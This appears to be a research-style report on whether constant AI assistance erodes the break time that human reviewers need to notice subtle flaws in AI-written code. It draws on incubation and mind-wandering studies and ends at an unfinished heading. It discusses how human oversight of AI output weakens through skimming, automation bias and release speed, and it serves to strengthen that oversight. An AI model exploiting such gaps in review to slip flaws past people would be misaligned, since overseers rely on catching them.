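# Does constant AI assistance erode the incubation time that human oversight depends on?

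## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In the psychology of problem solving, incubation means setting a problem aside after working on it and then returning to it. People have long reported that answers come to them this way, often on a walk, and psychologists have studied such reports for about a century. Companies and regulators count on people to check the work of AI assistants (chatbots, coding agents and other programs that answer questions or produce work on request). If people do some of that checking in idle moments after leaving their desks, and if assistants now fill those moments, people may miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

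In an invented example, an engineer works on the booking system of a small theatre. An AI coding assistant has written the part that sells a seat, and her job is to approve the change or send it back. The code checks that the seat is free, takes the payment, and then marks the seat as sold. She reads the code for twenty minutes, runs the tests, and approves the change when they pass. On the walk home, thinking about nothing much, she realises that two customers can pay for the same seat if the code checks it for both before marking it as sold to either. The tests missed this because they simulate one customer at a time. She messages a colleague, who withdraws the change before it reaches the public.

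### The terms, through the engineer's case

The engineer is a *reviewer*, a person who checks AI output before anyone uses it. *Oversight* is human checking of AI output or actions, with the power to correct or stop them. Her checking counts as oversight because she can refuse the change or have it withdrawn. The double sale is a *subtle flaw*, an error that a quick reading does not reveal. Each line does what it appears to do, and the fault lies in what can happen between one line and the next. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software work, warns that plausible-looking but flawed code can give people false confidence. Prose has subtle flaws too. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) built a checking task around passages that misreport their evidence or draw conclusions it does not warrant.

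Her twenty minutes of reading are the *preparation*, the work done on a problem before setting it aside. The term comes from Graham Wallas. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) describes his scheme as conscious preparation, then incubation, then sudden illumination, then verification. Illumination is more commonly called *insight*, a sudden solution or realisation that often comes after being stuck. People get stuck on a *fixation*, a wrong idea or reading that keeps coming to mind. The engineer's fixation was a picture of one customer buying one seat. As long as she held it, the code looked fine each time she reread it.

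The engineer's case fits the scheme imperfectly because she thought she had finished. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes preparation as an initial period of unsuccessful work, so the person who takes the break knows that the problem is still unsolved. A break may do less for a flaw that nobody suspects than for a puzzle that someone knows is unsolved.

The *incubation effect* is any gain from taking a break, compared with working without one. Seabrook and Dienes stress in *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect* that this definition does not explain why a break helps, and that the usual experiment keeps the total working time equal. For reviewers, the experiment would compare twenty minutes of uninterrupted reading with two ten-minute sessions separated by a walk. If the people who took the walk found more flaws on average, that would be an incubation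 effect, whatever the cause. The engineer's story could not establish one even if it were true, because people rarely tell stories about walks on which nothing came to mind, and she might have seen the problem after five more minutes at her desk.

Two other terms are easily confused with incubation. *Unfilled time* is time with no demanding task, when the mind is free to drift. *Mind-wandering* is a shift of attention to thoughts unrelated to the task at hand, as Shelat and Schooler define it in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*. *Time, valence, and imagination* also applies the term to thought that arises when there is no task. Unfilled time and mind-wandering can each occur without the other. The engineer's mind could wander during a meeting, and she could spend an unfilled walk deliberately planning dinner.

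Incubation requires neither of these. Seabrook and Dienes note that experimenters usually give people an unrelated activity during the break to keep them from working on the problem. If the engineer had gone straight from the seat-selling code to another AI-written change, she would still have set the first one aside. So if an assistant occupies her walk, she loses unfilled time but not necessarily the break. The worry about assistants holds only if that difference matters.

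*Cognitive offloading* is using a tool or other aid to reduce one's own mental work, as the engineer would if she asked the assistant for a summary of the code instead of tracing it herself. Calculators take over computation and search engines take over memory; generative AI, according to *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, can also take over reasoning and evaluation, which are the reviewer's own job. *Automation bias* is relying on an automated system's output, or on its lack of a warning, when other available evidence shows the system is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms, acting on bad advice and overlooking what the system failed to flag. The engineer would show automation bias if she approved the code because an AI bug-finder reported nothing, although a customer's complaint about a double sale was in her inbox. If neither the complaint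 nor any other evidence contradicted the bug-finder, her approval would be an ordinary miss. *Delayed access* means making AI help available only after the person has worked alone.

### Why the reviewer's attention matters

AI systems now write much of the work that people review. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's Claude models write about 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The team has moved most of the reading to machines and treats human attention as the scarce resource. An automated classifier decides, based on risk, whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated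 75% of Its New Code*. Nobody has measured the share across the industry.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth objects that such rules leave open whether overseers will have the attention or motivation to do the work, and how long they could sustain it.

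Some forms of oversight leave no time for second thoughts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a person as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they watch and step in when something looks wrong, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review overall performance. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of AI agents by practice, into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. An auditor can sleep on a puzzling record, but someone monitoring an agent in real time may have only seconds to stop it, so a realisation on the way home comes too late. The engineer was in the loop, and her realisation was useful only because the change had not yet reached the public. The Claude Code team allows similar time for second thoughts by having employees use a change first, releasing it gradually and keeping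 the ability to roll it back.

### Four claims inside one worry

The worry that constant assistance weakens oversight by removing time for incubation combines four claims:

1. Unfilled time helps people notice flaws, and not only produce ideas.
2. Constant assistance reduces or fills that time.
3. Reviewers of AI output catch a meaningful share of flaws in this way.
4. Nothing else that assistants do makes up for the loss.

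The worry is correct only if all four claims are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole worry about a 24 per cent chance.

This report distinguishes noticing from producing because incubation research grew up around producing. In a typical task, described by Gilhooly, people list as many unusual uses as they can for a brick or a paperclip. They know what is wanted, and any good idea counts. The engineer had no such request. She had to think of the question (what if there are two customers?) before she could answer it, and a pause could help people find uses for a brick without helping them think of a question like hers.

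Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, illustrates the claim that assistance fills the gaps with a story from his student days. While he waited outside his professor's office, he rehearsed his question and thought about what to discuss. A student today can ask a chatbot at midnight and get an answer in seconds, without waiting or rehearsing. Akhtar lists "protected idleness" among the qualities that technology should have. His story shows how a gap can close, but assistants also finish work sooner, and people might spend some of the saved time doing nothing in particular. Workplace evidence is needed to determine which happens more.

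The effect on oversight depends partly on how many flaws reviewers catch this way, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the reviewers at the engineer's firm catch 100 subtle flaws a year, ten of them while away from the desk. Assistants then take up half of the reviewers' unfilled time, and five of those ten flaws go unnoticed. If AI checking tools find three of the five, the firm misses two more flaws than before. If the tools also find a dozen flaws that reviewers would have missed even with all their unfilled time, the firm is much better off, unless the flaws still missed are the expensive ones. If reviewers had caught only one of the 100 flaws away from the desk, the firm would have had little to lose.

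The worry is justified only if the flaws people notice in unfilled time are ones that other checks tend to miss. The Claude Code team has a second agent review each change in a fresh context, without the working history of the agent that wrote it, which is one way to get a fresh look without anyone having to take a break. Assistants might also improve the human's own checking. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* argues that offloading can free mental capacity for checking assumptions or testing edge cases. Two customers buying the same seat is one such edge case.

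### Five things that "time to think" can mean

"Time to think" can mean incubation, time spent examining the output, work done alone before seeing the AI's answer, rest from fatigue, or practice that builds skill. Much of the evidence people cite for the worry about incubation concerns something else on this list. AI assistance could affect any of the five, but the remedies differ. In the engineer's case, any one of them can also change without the others changing.

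Incubation is the time between setting a problem aside and coming back to it. One day, a code reviewer does an hour of other reviews and then reads the seat-selling code for twenty minutes without a break. Another day, she reads it for ten minutes, does the same hour of other reviews, and reads it for ten more. Her reading time is the same and she finishes about equally tired, but only the second day includes incubation.

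The minutes of examination change if she reads for five minutes instead of twenty, while the hour and the walk home afterwards stay the same. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports a complaint of this kind from customers, who say that developers are stretched thin and skim many proposed changes instead of reading them closely. More reading time would address that complaint even if developers spent no time away from the code.

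Or she could use the same twenty minutes in a different order, spending the first five writing down how selling a seat could go wrong before she opens the assistant's summary. Normally she opens the summary first and then reads the code. Designers who delay access to AI suggestions want to encourage this kind of independent work. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) catalogues one interface that requires an unaided decision before it reveals the AI's suggestion, and another that holds the suggestion back for 30 seconds so that users can form their own hypothesis. Users are supposed to spend those 30 seconds working on the problem, so the delay adds preparation rather than time away from the problem.

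Rest is harder to separate from incubation, because a walk provides both. The review article *Creativity* lists relaxation among the ordinary effects of a break that could explain a gain without any hidden work on the problem. If the engineer reviews an unfamiliar change in the morning instead of at the end of the day, she may do better because she is fresh, but not because of incubation, since she had not yet worked on it. If a walk improved her reading of new code as much as code she had already studied, rest would explain the gain. Only an extra gain on the code she had studied would point to incubation.

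Practice builds skill over months and years. A second engineer could have the same twenty minutes, order of work, good night's sleep and walk home, but if he has no experience of programs that serve many users at once, the double sale may never occur to him. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires the expertise of pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, and that a human who is nominally in the loop may become less able to check the system over time. An engineer who lets an assistant write all her code could lose her skill in this way even if she still took all her walks, and protecting the walks would not restore it.

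## How a pause could help someone notice a flaw

Psychologists disagree about why setting a problem aside helps, and their explanations differ on what kind of break is needed. Under some explanations, the engineer would get the full benefit of her walk even if she spent it asking an assistant about another task, but under others, using the assistant would undo that benefit.

Much of the evidence comes from the Remote Associates Test, in which the solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each of them. For *stick*, *maker* and *point*, the answer is *match*. Many people first think of *pin*, which goes with *stick* and *point* but not *maker*, and then keep coming back to it. The puzzles are very different from reviewing code, but experimenters can use them to get people stuck on purpose.

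### Fixation that fades

The simplest explanation is forgetting. Each time people retrieve a wrong idea, it becomes easier to retrieve again, so continued effort can leave them more stuck. During a break, the wrong idea fades and other ideas can come to mind more easily. The engineer would be less likely to keep picturing one customer buying one seat.

Dodds, Ward and Smith, in *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, describe a 1991 experiment by Smith and Blankenship that fits this account. People tried twenty word puzzles for 30 seconds each, with or without misleading clues, then tried again either immediately or after reading a story for five minutes. The break helped only those who had seen misleading clues. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, people who took no break remembered the misleading clues better than those who did. It made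 no difference whether they spent the break doing a listening task or doing nothing.

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2016), in *Interrupted*, compared students who worked on each puzzle for 30 seconds straight with students who had three ten-second turns. The second group worked on other puzzles of the same kind between turns, so the gaps gave them no rest. On ten misleading puzzles, they solved 4.2 on average, compared with 3.1 for students who worked continuously. On ten ordinary puzzles, the two groups did about equally well. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, add evidence that deliberately forgetting misleading associations protects people from getting stuck.

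If forgetting were the whole story, longer breaks should help more. In their second experiment, Sio and colleagues gave students breaks of zero, five or ten minutes before a second try at the puzzles they had failed. Among students who had worked continuously, the success rates were 19, 27 and 20 per cent, so the longer break did no good. (The gap between five and ten minutes fell short of statistical significance.)

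A variant called the fresh-look hypothesis avoids this difficulty because it requires only that people stop attending to the problem. Gilhooly cites a study by Segal in which people worked on a geometry puzzle until they felt stuck, then spent 4 or 12 minutes doing a crossword or browsing newspapers. The break helped, and neither its length nor the activity mattered. But in an experiment that Dodds and colleagues review, 73 per cent of people returned from a three-minute break to the same solution they had been trying before.

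### A change of context

A wrong idea may also be tied to the circumstances in which a person had it. Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, had students memorise misleading words shown over photographs of places, such as an airport or a restaurant. The students then saw each word puzzle over the photograph paired with its misleading words, and had five seconds to solve it. They got a second try either almost immediately or two to three minutes later, over the same photograph or a new one.

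A new photograph helped only after the delay. Smith and Beda suggest that time is a kind of context, and that a few seconds are too short to leave it. The students with old and new photographs waited equally long, so extra time for hidden thinking cannot explain the difference. But the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The key finding, that a new photograph helps more after a delay than without one, was statistically significant only when they pooled their two experiments, with 266 students in all.

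Seabrook and Dienes go further and propose that incubation may be nothing more than the benefit of working in two contexts. Their 60 students searched a letter grid for animal names before one session of anagrams, and a grid of fruit and vegetable names before the other. The break improved performance on anagrams with answers from those categories by about 13 percentage points, after a correction for practice, but did not improve performance on unrelated anagrams. However, the grids hinted at the answers, whereas a walk through a park offers no such hint about selling theatre seats. The experiment therefore shows that a helpful new context works, but not that any new context would.

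### Work that goes on unnoticed

Other psychologists think the mind makes progress on the problem during the break. In the usual version, called spreading activation, memory is a network in which activity in one idea spreads to related ideas. After someone stops working on the *stick, maker, point* puzzle, activity from those words may still spread to *match*.

Gilhooly bases his case for unconscious work on experiments in which the break comes before people start the task. Participants hear that they will have to list unusual uses for an object, do something else for a while, and then start listing. They did better than people who took no break and people whose break came partway through. Forgetting a fixation cannot explain the gain, because they had not yet had a chance to become fixated. In another of his experiments, a verbal task benefited more from a break spent on a spatial activity,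 and vice versa. This would be expected if unconscious work competes with the break activity for the same mental resources.

The timing results of Sio and colleagues also favour spreading activation. Students who had worked in short turns did best after a ten-minute break, when they solved 27 per cent of their leftover puzzles, against 20 per cent after five minutes. Continuous work may produce strong activation that fades quickly, and spaced work a weaker activation that lasts longer. But in a more direct test, students were no quicker to recognise *match* as a real word, as they should have been if it had been gaining activation. Sio and Ormerod also found no speed-up. Sio and colleagues reply that the recognition test may be too crude to detect weak activation.

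The theory may also apply only to some tasks. *Match* is already linked to all three clues, whereas the engineer had to picture the sale differently. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* tested problems that require this kind of rethinking, including working out how magic tricks are done, and found that neither a break nor sleep helped. Gilhooly himself doubts that unconscious work can follow a series of rule-governed steps, such as multiplying 364 by 279. If he is right, the engineer could not have unconsciously traced two purchases through the code. At most, a related thought, such as two people reaching for the last seat, could have come to mind, and she would then have worked out the rest consciously.

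Two other possibilities involve conscious thought. One is mind-wandering, although *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* reports that it had only limited effects, a dispute covered in the next section. The other is that people keep thinking about the problem during the break. Gilhooly rejects this explanation for laboratory studies, because people did the break activity just as well when they had an unfinished problem waiting. But the engineer has no other task on her walk, so she can keep going over the code. That would be extra working time rather than incubation, but an assistant that filled the walk would still take it away.

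### Cues met by chance

According to another theory, opportunistic assimilation, someone who gets stuck stores the problem in memory as unfinished, and later comes across something in their surroundings that reminds them of it and suggests a solution. For example, the engineer might see two people reach for the same seat on a bus and be reminded of the problem and see how to solve it.

Christensen and Schunn (2005), in *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects*, gave 40 students 45 minutes to work on eight puzzles. Every five minutes the experimenter interrupted with another puzzle, printed with its solution, and asked the student to rate its difficulty. Students were not told that half of these extra puzzles resembled ones they had tried and left unsolved. They later solved 53 per cent of the abandoned puzzles for which they saw such a cue, and 17 per cent of the others. They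 were also more likely to return at once to puzzles they had worked on for longer, with an average of nearly four minutes of earlier work on those puzzles and just over two on the rest. The time since they had left the puzzle made no difference.

Those cues came with worked solutions, which people seldom get in everyday life. Shaw (2022), in *Diversity in Mathematical Insight Experiences in the Wild*, followed students who had failed a puzzle in the laboratory. They had to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, a plus sign and an equals sign into a correct equation (3² = 4 + 5). About half solved it within three days. One had overheard floormates talking about squaring both sides of an equation, and another had looked up at a mural showing *E = mc²*. In the second of her two studies, 21 of the 70 solvers (30 per cent, though the paper gives 24) credited a hint in their surroundings. These are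 the students' own accounts, and Shaw had no comparison group kept away from hints.

Laboratory tests have mostly failed to show that chance hints help. In the studies Shaw reviews, hints shown during a break did not help unless people knew to look out for them. She objects that those studies allowed only 10 to 30 seconds of work beforehand, too little for anyone to get properly stuck. What people do during the break may also matter. Sio and Ormerod found that on difficult puzzles a cue helped more after an undemanding break activity than after a demanding one, while on easy puzzles the opposite was true.

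### Rest

A break may help simply by letting people recover. In one experiment that Dodds and colleagues review, people who relaxed to music halfway through a geometry puzzle did better than people who spent the break memorising text or drawing shapes. But the people who relaxed did no better than those who skipped the break and worked five minutes longer.

*Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* treats incubation as separate from the recovery of attention through rest, with a different mechanism. Sio and colleagues tested whether rest explained the benefit of a break by mixing new puzzles into the second session. A break raised students' success on puzzles they had already failed but not on new ones, so rest does not explain the gain. However, those students had been working for ten minutes at most, and a reviewer at the end of a full day has much more to recover from.

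### What the theories predict for a reviewer

Suppose the engineer has read the seat-selling code, missed the flaw, and now uses an assistant for something else.

| If a pause works through | The break has to provide | Using an assistant on another task should |
|---|---|---|
| Fading fixation | Attention to something else | Do no harm |
| A new context | A different setting or subject | Do no harm, and might help if the subject is very different |
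| Unconscious work | Time and spare mental capacity | Do harm if the task is demanding or similar to the review |
| Free-running thought | Unfilled time | Do harm |
| Chance cues | Varied surroundings | Do harm if it keeps her from noticing them, or help if the cue turns up in the chat |
| Rest | Relief from effort | Do harm if the task is tiring |

Several of these theories could be true at once. Fading fixation has the most direct evidence, because experimenters created the fixation themselves and found that the benefit of a break appeared with it. That is mildly reassuring about assistants, and so is the finding by Dodds and colleagues that the activity during the break had no consistent effect across the studies they reviewed.

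The theories also differ on whether the reviewer has to look at the code again. Faded fixation, a new context and rest would all improve a second reading, but none of them explains why the engineer would think of the code on her way home. That requires a cue, a wandering thought or an association strong enough to reach awareness. If second readings provide most of the benefit, a firm could schedule them and worry less about how its reviewers spend their time away from the code.

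### A reviewer may not know there is a problem

The engineer thought she had finished, unlike the people in nearly all these experiments. Shaw's students left the laboratory with an unsolved puzzle and instructions to report any solution. In her second study, 90 per cent of the solvers said they had been stuck. Smith and Beda note that most theories of incubation require a person to get stuck first, which the engineer never did.

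This matters most for the theories that could explain her realisation on the walk. Opportunistic assimilation depends on a memory of having failed. Gilhooly suggests that an unsolved problem leaves a goal active below awareness, which strengthens any helpful association. Approving the change presumably ends that goal. A reviewer who approves with a nagging doubt, perhaps because she never checked what happens on a busy night, is more like the people in the experiments than one who approves with confidence.

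A scheduled second reading avoids part of this difficulty, because the reviewer returns to the code whether or not she suspects anything. She still has to find a flaw she has no particular reason to expect.

### When the answer comes too soon

An assistant can take away the work someone does on a problem before a pause, as well as the pause itself. Dodds and colleagues conclude that longer preparation increases the benefit of a break, largely because of a study by Silveira. People in her study had to work out how to join four short chains into one loop for 15 cents, given the price of opening and closing a link. In one experiment, 81 per cent of those who worked for 13 minutes, took a break of three and a half hours and then resumed solved the puzzle, against 38 per cent of those who worked straight through. In the combined results of this and an earlier experiment, people interrupted after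 only three minutes did no better than people who took no break.

A person who gets an instant answer may never reach those 13 minutes. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared programmers working with and without a language model. With the model, they had fewer "aha" moments and less of the sustained struggle that preceded those moments when they worked alone. One programmer working without the model had an "aha" moment on realising they had misread the question, which is close to the kind of insight a reviewer needs. However, the study counted moments of insight, and a programmer could have fewer of them and still write sound code.

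Using an assistant does not have to replace this work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in its logic-puzzle experiment that people's later skill depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept doing than on how often they asked for help. The experiment concerned practice, but the same distinction applies to preparation. The engineer has something to incubate if she reads the code closely before asking for a summary. But if she reads only the summary, she may never learn that the code takes the payment before marking the seat as sold, and without knowing that, she won't notice the flaw on a walk. If the summary describes the code as selling a seat to a customer, it could even cause the fixation, much as a misleading clue does.

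Gilhooly's experiments are an exception to the need for preparation, because a break helped people who hadn't yet started work. But they only had to think of uses for familiar objects. A reviewer has to learn what the code does before she can reconsider it.

### How much a lost pause could cost

A small model shows how these effects combine. Let *a* be the share of flaws that a reviewer catches at first reading, and let *q* be the chance that she notices a missed flaw later, in time to act. Then:

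share of flaws caught = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*

Suppose she catches 60 per cent of the flaws at first reading (*a* = 0.60) and later notices a tenth of those she missed (*q* = 0.10). In total, she catches 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64, or 64 per cent. These numbers, like the others below, are invented.

If constant assistance halves *q* to 0.05, the total falls to 0.62. If *q* stays at 0.10 but she reads less carefully, so that *a* falls to 0.55, the total is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.595. This modest decline in first reading lowers the total by more than twice as much as losing half of all later realisations. If both happen, the total is about 0.57. The two losses are equal at *q* = 0.20, where either one lowers the total from 0.68 to 0.64. Above that value, halving *q* lowers the total more than the five-point drop in *a* does.

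The next table keeps *a* at 0.60 and shows what happens to 100 flaws when *q* halves.

| *q* before halving | Flaws missed before | Flaws missed after | Increase in missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 36 | 38 | 6% |
| 0.30 | 28 | 34 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 30 | 50% |

The percentages in the last column depend only on *q*. A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of flaws at first reading would miss far fewer, but halving *q* from 0.30 would still increase those misses by 21 per cent. So the worry matters little if *q* is around 0.02 and a great deal if it is 0.30 or more. The model counts all flaws equally, however harmful they are.

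The value of *q* also depends on how long a firm waits before acting on an approval. If a reviewer would eventually notice 20 per cent of the flaws she missed, but would notice half of those only after the release, *q* is 0.10. If the firm releases every change within minutes, *q* is already close to zero, so using an assistant can barely reduce it.

Nobody can estimate *q* from the word puzzles, because the solvers knew which puzzles they had failed to solve. Proofreading studies come closer, since readers do not know where the errors are. A firm could measure *q* directly by planting known flaws in changes that will never be released and recording which ones reviewers report at first reading and which only later. A random half of the reviewers could go without assistants between reviews. Comparing the two groups would show how much of *q* depends on unfilled time.

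## Experiments on incubation and mind-wandering

Most laboratory studies of incubation test whether a break improves a second attempt at a problem, and do not measure *q*. The evidence that breaks help is fairly good. The evidence is much weaker for the popular idea that they help because the mind wanders. Mind-wandering is what the engineer would lose if an assistant occupied her walk home.

### The standard experiment

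The standard experiment compares people who take a break with people who work straight through for the same total time, to separate the benefit of the break from the benefit of trying twice. In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, 85 people listed unusual uses for a brick and a plastic bottle, spent about 15 minutes on a simple matching task, and then tried again. They listed about one standard deviation more uses the second time. But they also improved by about half a standard deviation on two objects that were new to the task, newspapers and chopsticks, which suggests that much of the improvement came from practice. Since everyone took the break, the experiment cannot show how much the break added.

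New problems are a useful check because practice and rest should help with old and new problems alike, whereas incubation should help only with old ones. In this experiment, the gain in the number of ideas was about 0.3 standard deviations larger for old objects than for new ones. The difference between old and new objects in the originality of the ideas was not statistically significant.

### How much a break helps

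Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that breaks helped on average. Later papers quote the effect size as either 0.29 or 0.32. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, pooled 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks and found an average effect size of 0.393 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533).

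These numbers are values of Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation on some test is 10 points, a *d* of 0.39 is a gap of about four points. With bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person who took a break will do better than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the break had no effect. A firm with hundreds of reviewers might care about an effect of that size, but a single reviewer would struggle to notice it in her own work.

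The true effect is probably smaller, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones. This *publication bias* inflates estimates most when experiments are small. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 and each experiment compares 30 people who took a break with 30 who did not. The observed effect would have to reach about 0.52 to be statistically significant, which would happen in only about one experiment in five. If journals published only those experiments, every published effect would be too large. Detecting an effect of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 175 people in each group.

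Some researchers in the literature that Sio and Ormerod review found no incubation effect, so journals have not published only positive results. But research on creativity training, a neighbouring field, gives reason for caution. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, a meta-analysis covering five decades of studies, found an average effect size of 0.53, which fell to between 0.29 and 0.32 after a correction for publication bias. The median study had 53 participants. If the average incubation effect shrank in the same proportion, Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.39 would become about 0.23.

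The other field is closer to incubation. Some psychologists had reported that people make better complex choices after a few minutes of distraction than after thinking the choice over. *On making the right choice* describes a replication that found no such advantage among 399 people, under the conditions thought most favourable. The earlier positive reports had come from small studies. The evidence for incubation is broader than the evidence for this distraction effect, and includes the fixation experiments, in which a break helped only when the theory predicted it would. The incubation effect is therefore unlikely to disappear altogether.

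### Which problems and which breaks

Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped most with divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question, such as uses for a brick. Breaks helped less with verbal or visual puzzles that have a single answer. For the engineer, finding the double sale is like solving a puzzle, but listing every way in which selling a seat could go wrong would be closer to divergent thinking. A firm that wanted its reviewers to get more from their breaks might therefore ask them for such a list before the break and again after it.

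Longer preparation was also associated with a larger benefit, consistent with Silveira's chain puzzle. But the two meta-analyses differ on whether it matters what people do during the break, which is the most important question for AI assistance. Sio and Ormerod found a smaller benefit when people did a demanding task during the break, and for word puzzles an easy task worked better than rest. Liu and colleagues found that the demands of the break task made no difference. Their meta-analysis covered only creative tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Comparisons of this kind are also unreliable, because studies with demanding breaks may differ from studies with easy ones in many other ways, such as break length or problem difficulty.

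An experiment that varies only the break task avoids this difficulty. In *Enhancing Verbal Creativity via Brief Interventions During an Incubation Interval* (Hao, Ku and colleagues, 2014), 37 students thought of an unusual use for an object, spent 28 seconds on a break task, and then tried to think of another use. Their ideas became more original after they tried to solve riddles or reflected on their first ideas, but not after they named words beginning with a given character or listed the ordinary features of objects. Hao and colleagues conclude that the kind of thinking during the break matters more than how demanding it is, and that loose association helps. However, reflecting on one's ideas is not really a break from them, and 28 seconds is very short.

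The effect on the engineer depends on how she uses the assistant during a break. Working through a hard database problem with it would be demanding, which Sio and Ormerod's evidence suggests hurts incubation and Liu and colleagues' evidence suggests is harmless. Asking it for film recommendations is probably no more demanding than the easy tasks experimenters use to fill breaks. Neither result supports a general rule that people must do nothing during a break.

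### Whether the mind has to wander

Easy tasks leave room for stray thoughts, so Sio and Ormerod's result suggested that breaks help by letting the mind wander. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, tested this idea on 145 students. Each student first listed unusual uses for two objects, with two minutes for each. Then came a 12-minute break, which differed between groups:

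- Students with the easy task watched digits appear on a screen and judged whether the occasional coloured digit was odd or even.
- Students with the demanding task made the same judgement about the digit that had come just before a coloured question mark, so they had to keep each digit in mind.
- Students in the rest group sat quietly.
- Students in the last group had no break.

Afterwards, everyone listed uses for the two old objects and two new ones. On the old objects, students who had done the easy task improved more in originality than those in every other group. On the new objects, the groups did not differ significantly, so the easy task had not made students generally more creative or less tired. Students with the easy task had also reported more mind-wandering than students with the demanding task (2.47 against 2.15 on a five-point scale), but had not reported thinking about the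 objects more.

The rest group's results don't fit this explanation well. Students who sat quietly scored 2.35 for mind-wandering, which was not significantly different from the easy-task group, yet they improved no more than students who had no break. Baird and colleagues caution that the rest group's mind-wandering score is hard to interpret, because someone without a task has nothing to wander from. Even so, 12 minutes of sitting quietly, which is about as close as a laboratory gets to unfilled time, brought no detectable benefit. The easy task that did help took up part of the students' attention, as an undemanding exchange with an assistant might.

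Baird and colleagues also found that habitual daydreamers gave more original answers, but the correlation was weak and about as strong for new objects (0.20) as for old ones (0.22). Incubation cannot explain this pattern, because people had no earlier chance to think about the new objects.

### Attempts to confirm the result

Smeekens and Kane (2016), in *Working Memory Capacity, Mind Wandering, and Creative Cognition*, interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. Across several experiments, including one modelled closely on Baird and colleagues' study, people whose minds wandered more during the break did no better at listing uses. Steindorf and colleagues repeated the test with a 12-minute easy task and also found no significant correlation.

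Unlike the other two groups of researchers, Murray, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared an easy break task with a demanding one to see whether causing more mind-wandering would produce better ideas. *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* reports their two preregistered studies. In the first, 186 people did an easy or a demanding digit task before they saw the object they had to think of uses for, so they had no earlier work to incubate. In the second, 257 people spent two minutes thinking of uses for a marble or a balloon before the break task.

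In the second study, the easy task made people's minds wander more. They were thinking about something other than the digits in 44 per cent of the spot checks, compared with 13 per cent for those with the demanding task. But when both groups returned to their old object, raters gave their ideas almost the same average score, 2.48 out of 5 after the easy task and 2.51 after the demanding one. Those averages imply a difference of about −0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.19, which is consistent with a small benefit of wandering but not a large one.

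The two teams' methods differed in ways that might matter. Baird and colleagues tested students and gave higher scores to uncommon answers, whereas Murray and colleagues recruited older people online and had raters judge how imaginative each answer was. Murray and colleagues also tried automated scoring and still found no effect. Since everyone in their studies had a break, their result counts against a benefit from mind-wandering but doesn't bear on whether breaks help.

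Murray and colleagues think that earlier researchers, including themselves, measured the wrong thing. Researchers usually measure whether a person's thoughts are on the task. By that measure, someone who spends the break worrying about an exam or replaying an argument with a partner is mind-wandering, although their thoughts are stuck. Off-task thoughts are often plans, which also have a fairly narrow focus. If new ideas come from thoughts that move freely between subjects, researchers should measure that movement. They should also study problems that people care about, over days or weeks instead of 15 minutes.

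On this view, the engineer would gain little from a walk spent rehearsing a complaint to her landlord, even with her phone switched off. The argument is plausible, but it replaces the original hypothesis with one that these experiments did not test. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it "a matter of what evidence there might be, not what evidence there is".

Some studies link mind-wandering to better performance. Leszczynski and colleagues (2017) found that people whose minds wandered more during a break solved more word puzzles afterwards. However, the puzzles were new, so people could not have been incubating them during the break, and Murray and colleagues point out that people may have spent the break thinking about the coming puzzles. In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, people who knew their minds were wandering improved more on easy word puzzles they had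 already tried, with a correlation of 0.39. But there were only two easy puzzles, and this was one of many correlations the researchers checked. They found no link for harder puzzles or for listing uses of an object.

Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, compared an easy digit task with a focused-breathing exercise. People who did the breathing exercise came up with better uses afterwards, although they reported less mind-wandering, and the digit task produced no incubation effect. A 2026 paper on adolescents, *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought*, calls the evidence on mind-wandering and creativity mixed, which is a fair description of the correlations. The experiments that induced mind-wandering seem to give less support to the idea that it helps creativity, since Baird and colleagues found a benefit but Murray and colleagues and Teng and Lien did not.

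### Ideas in daily life

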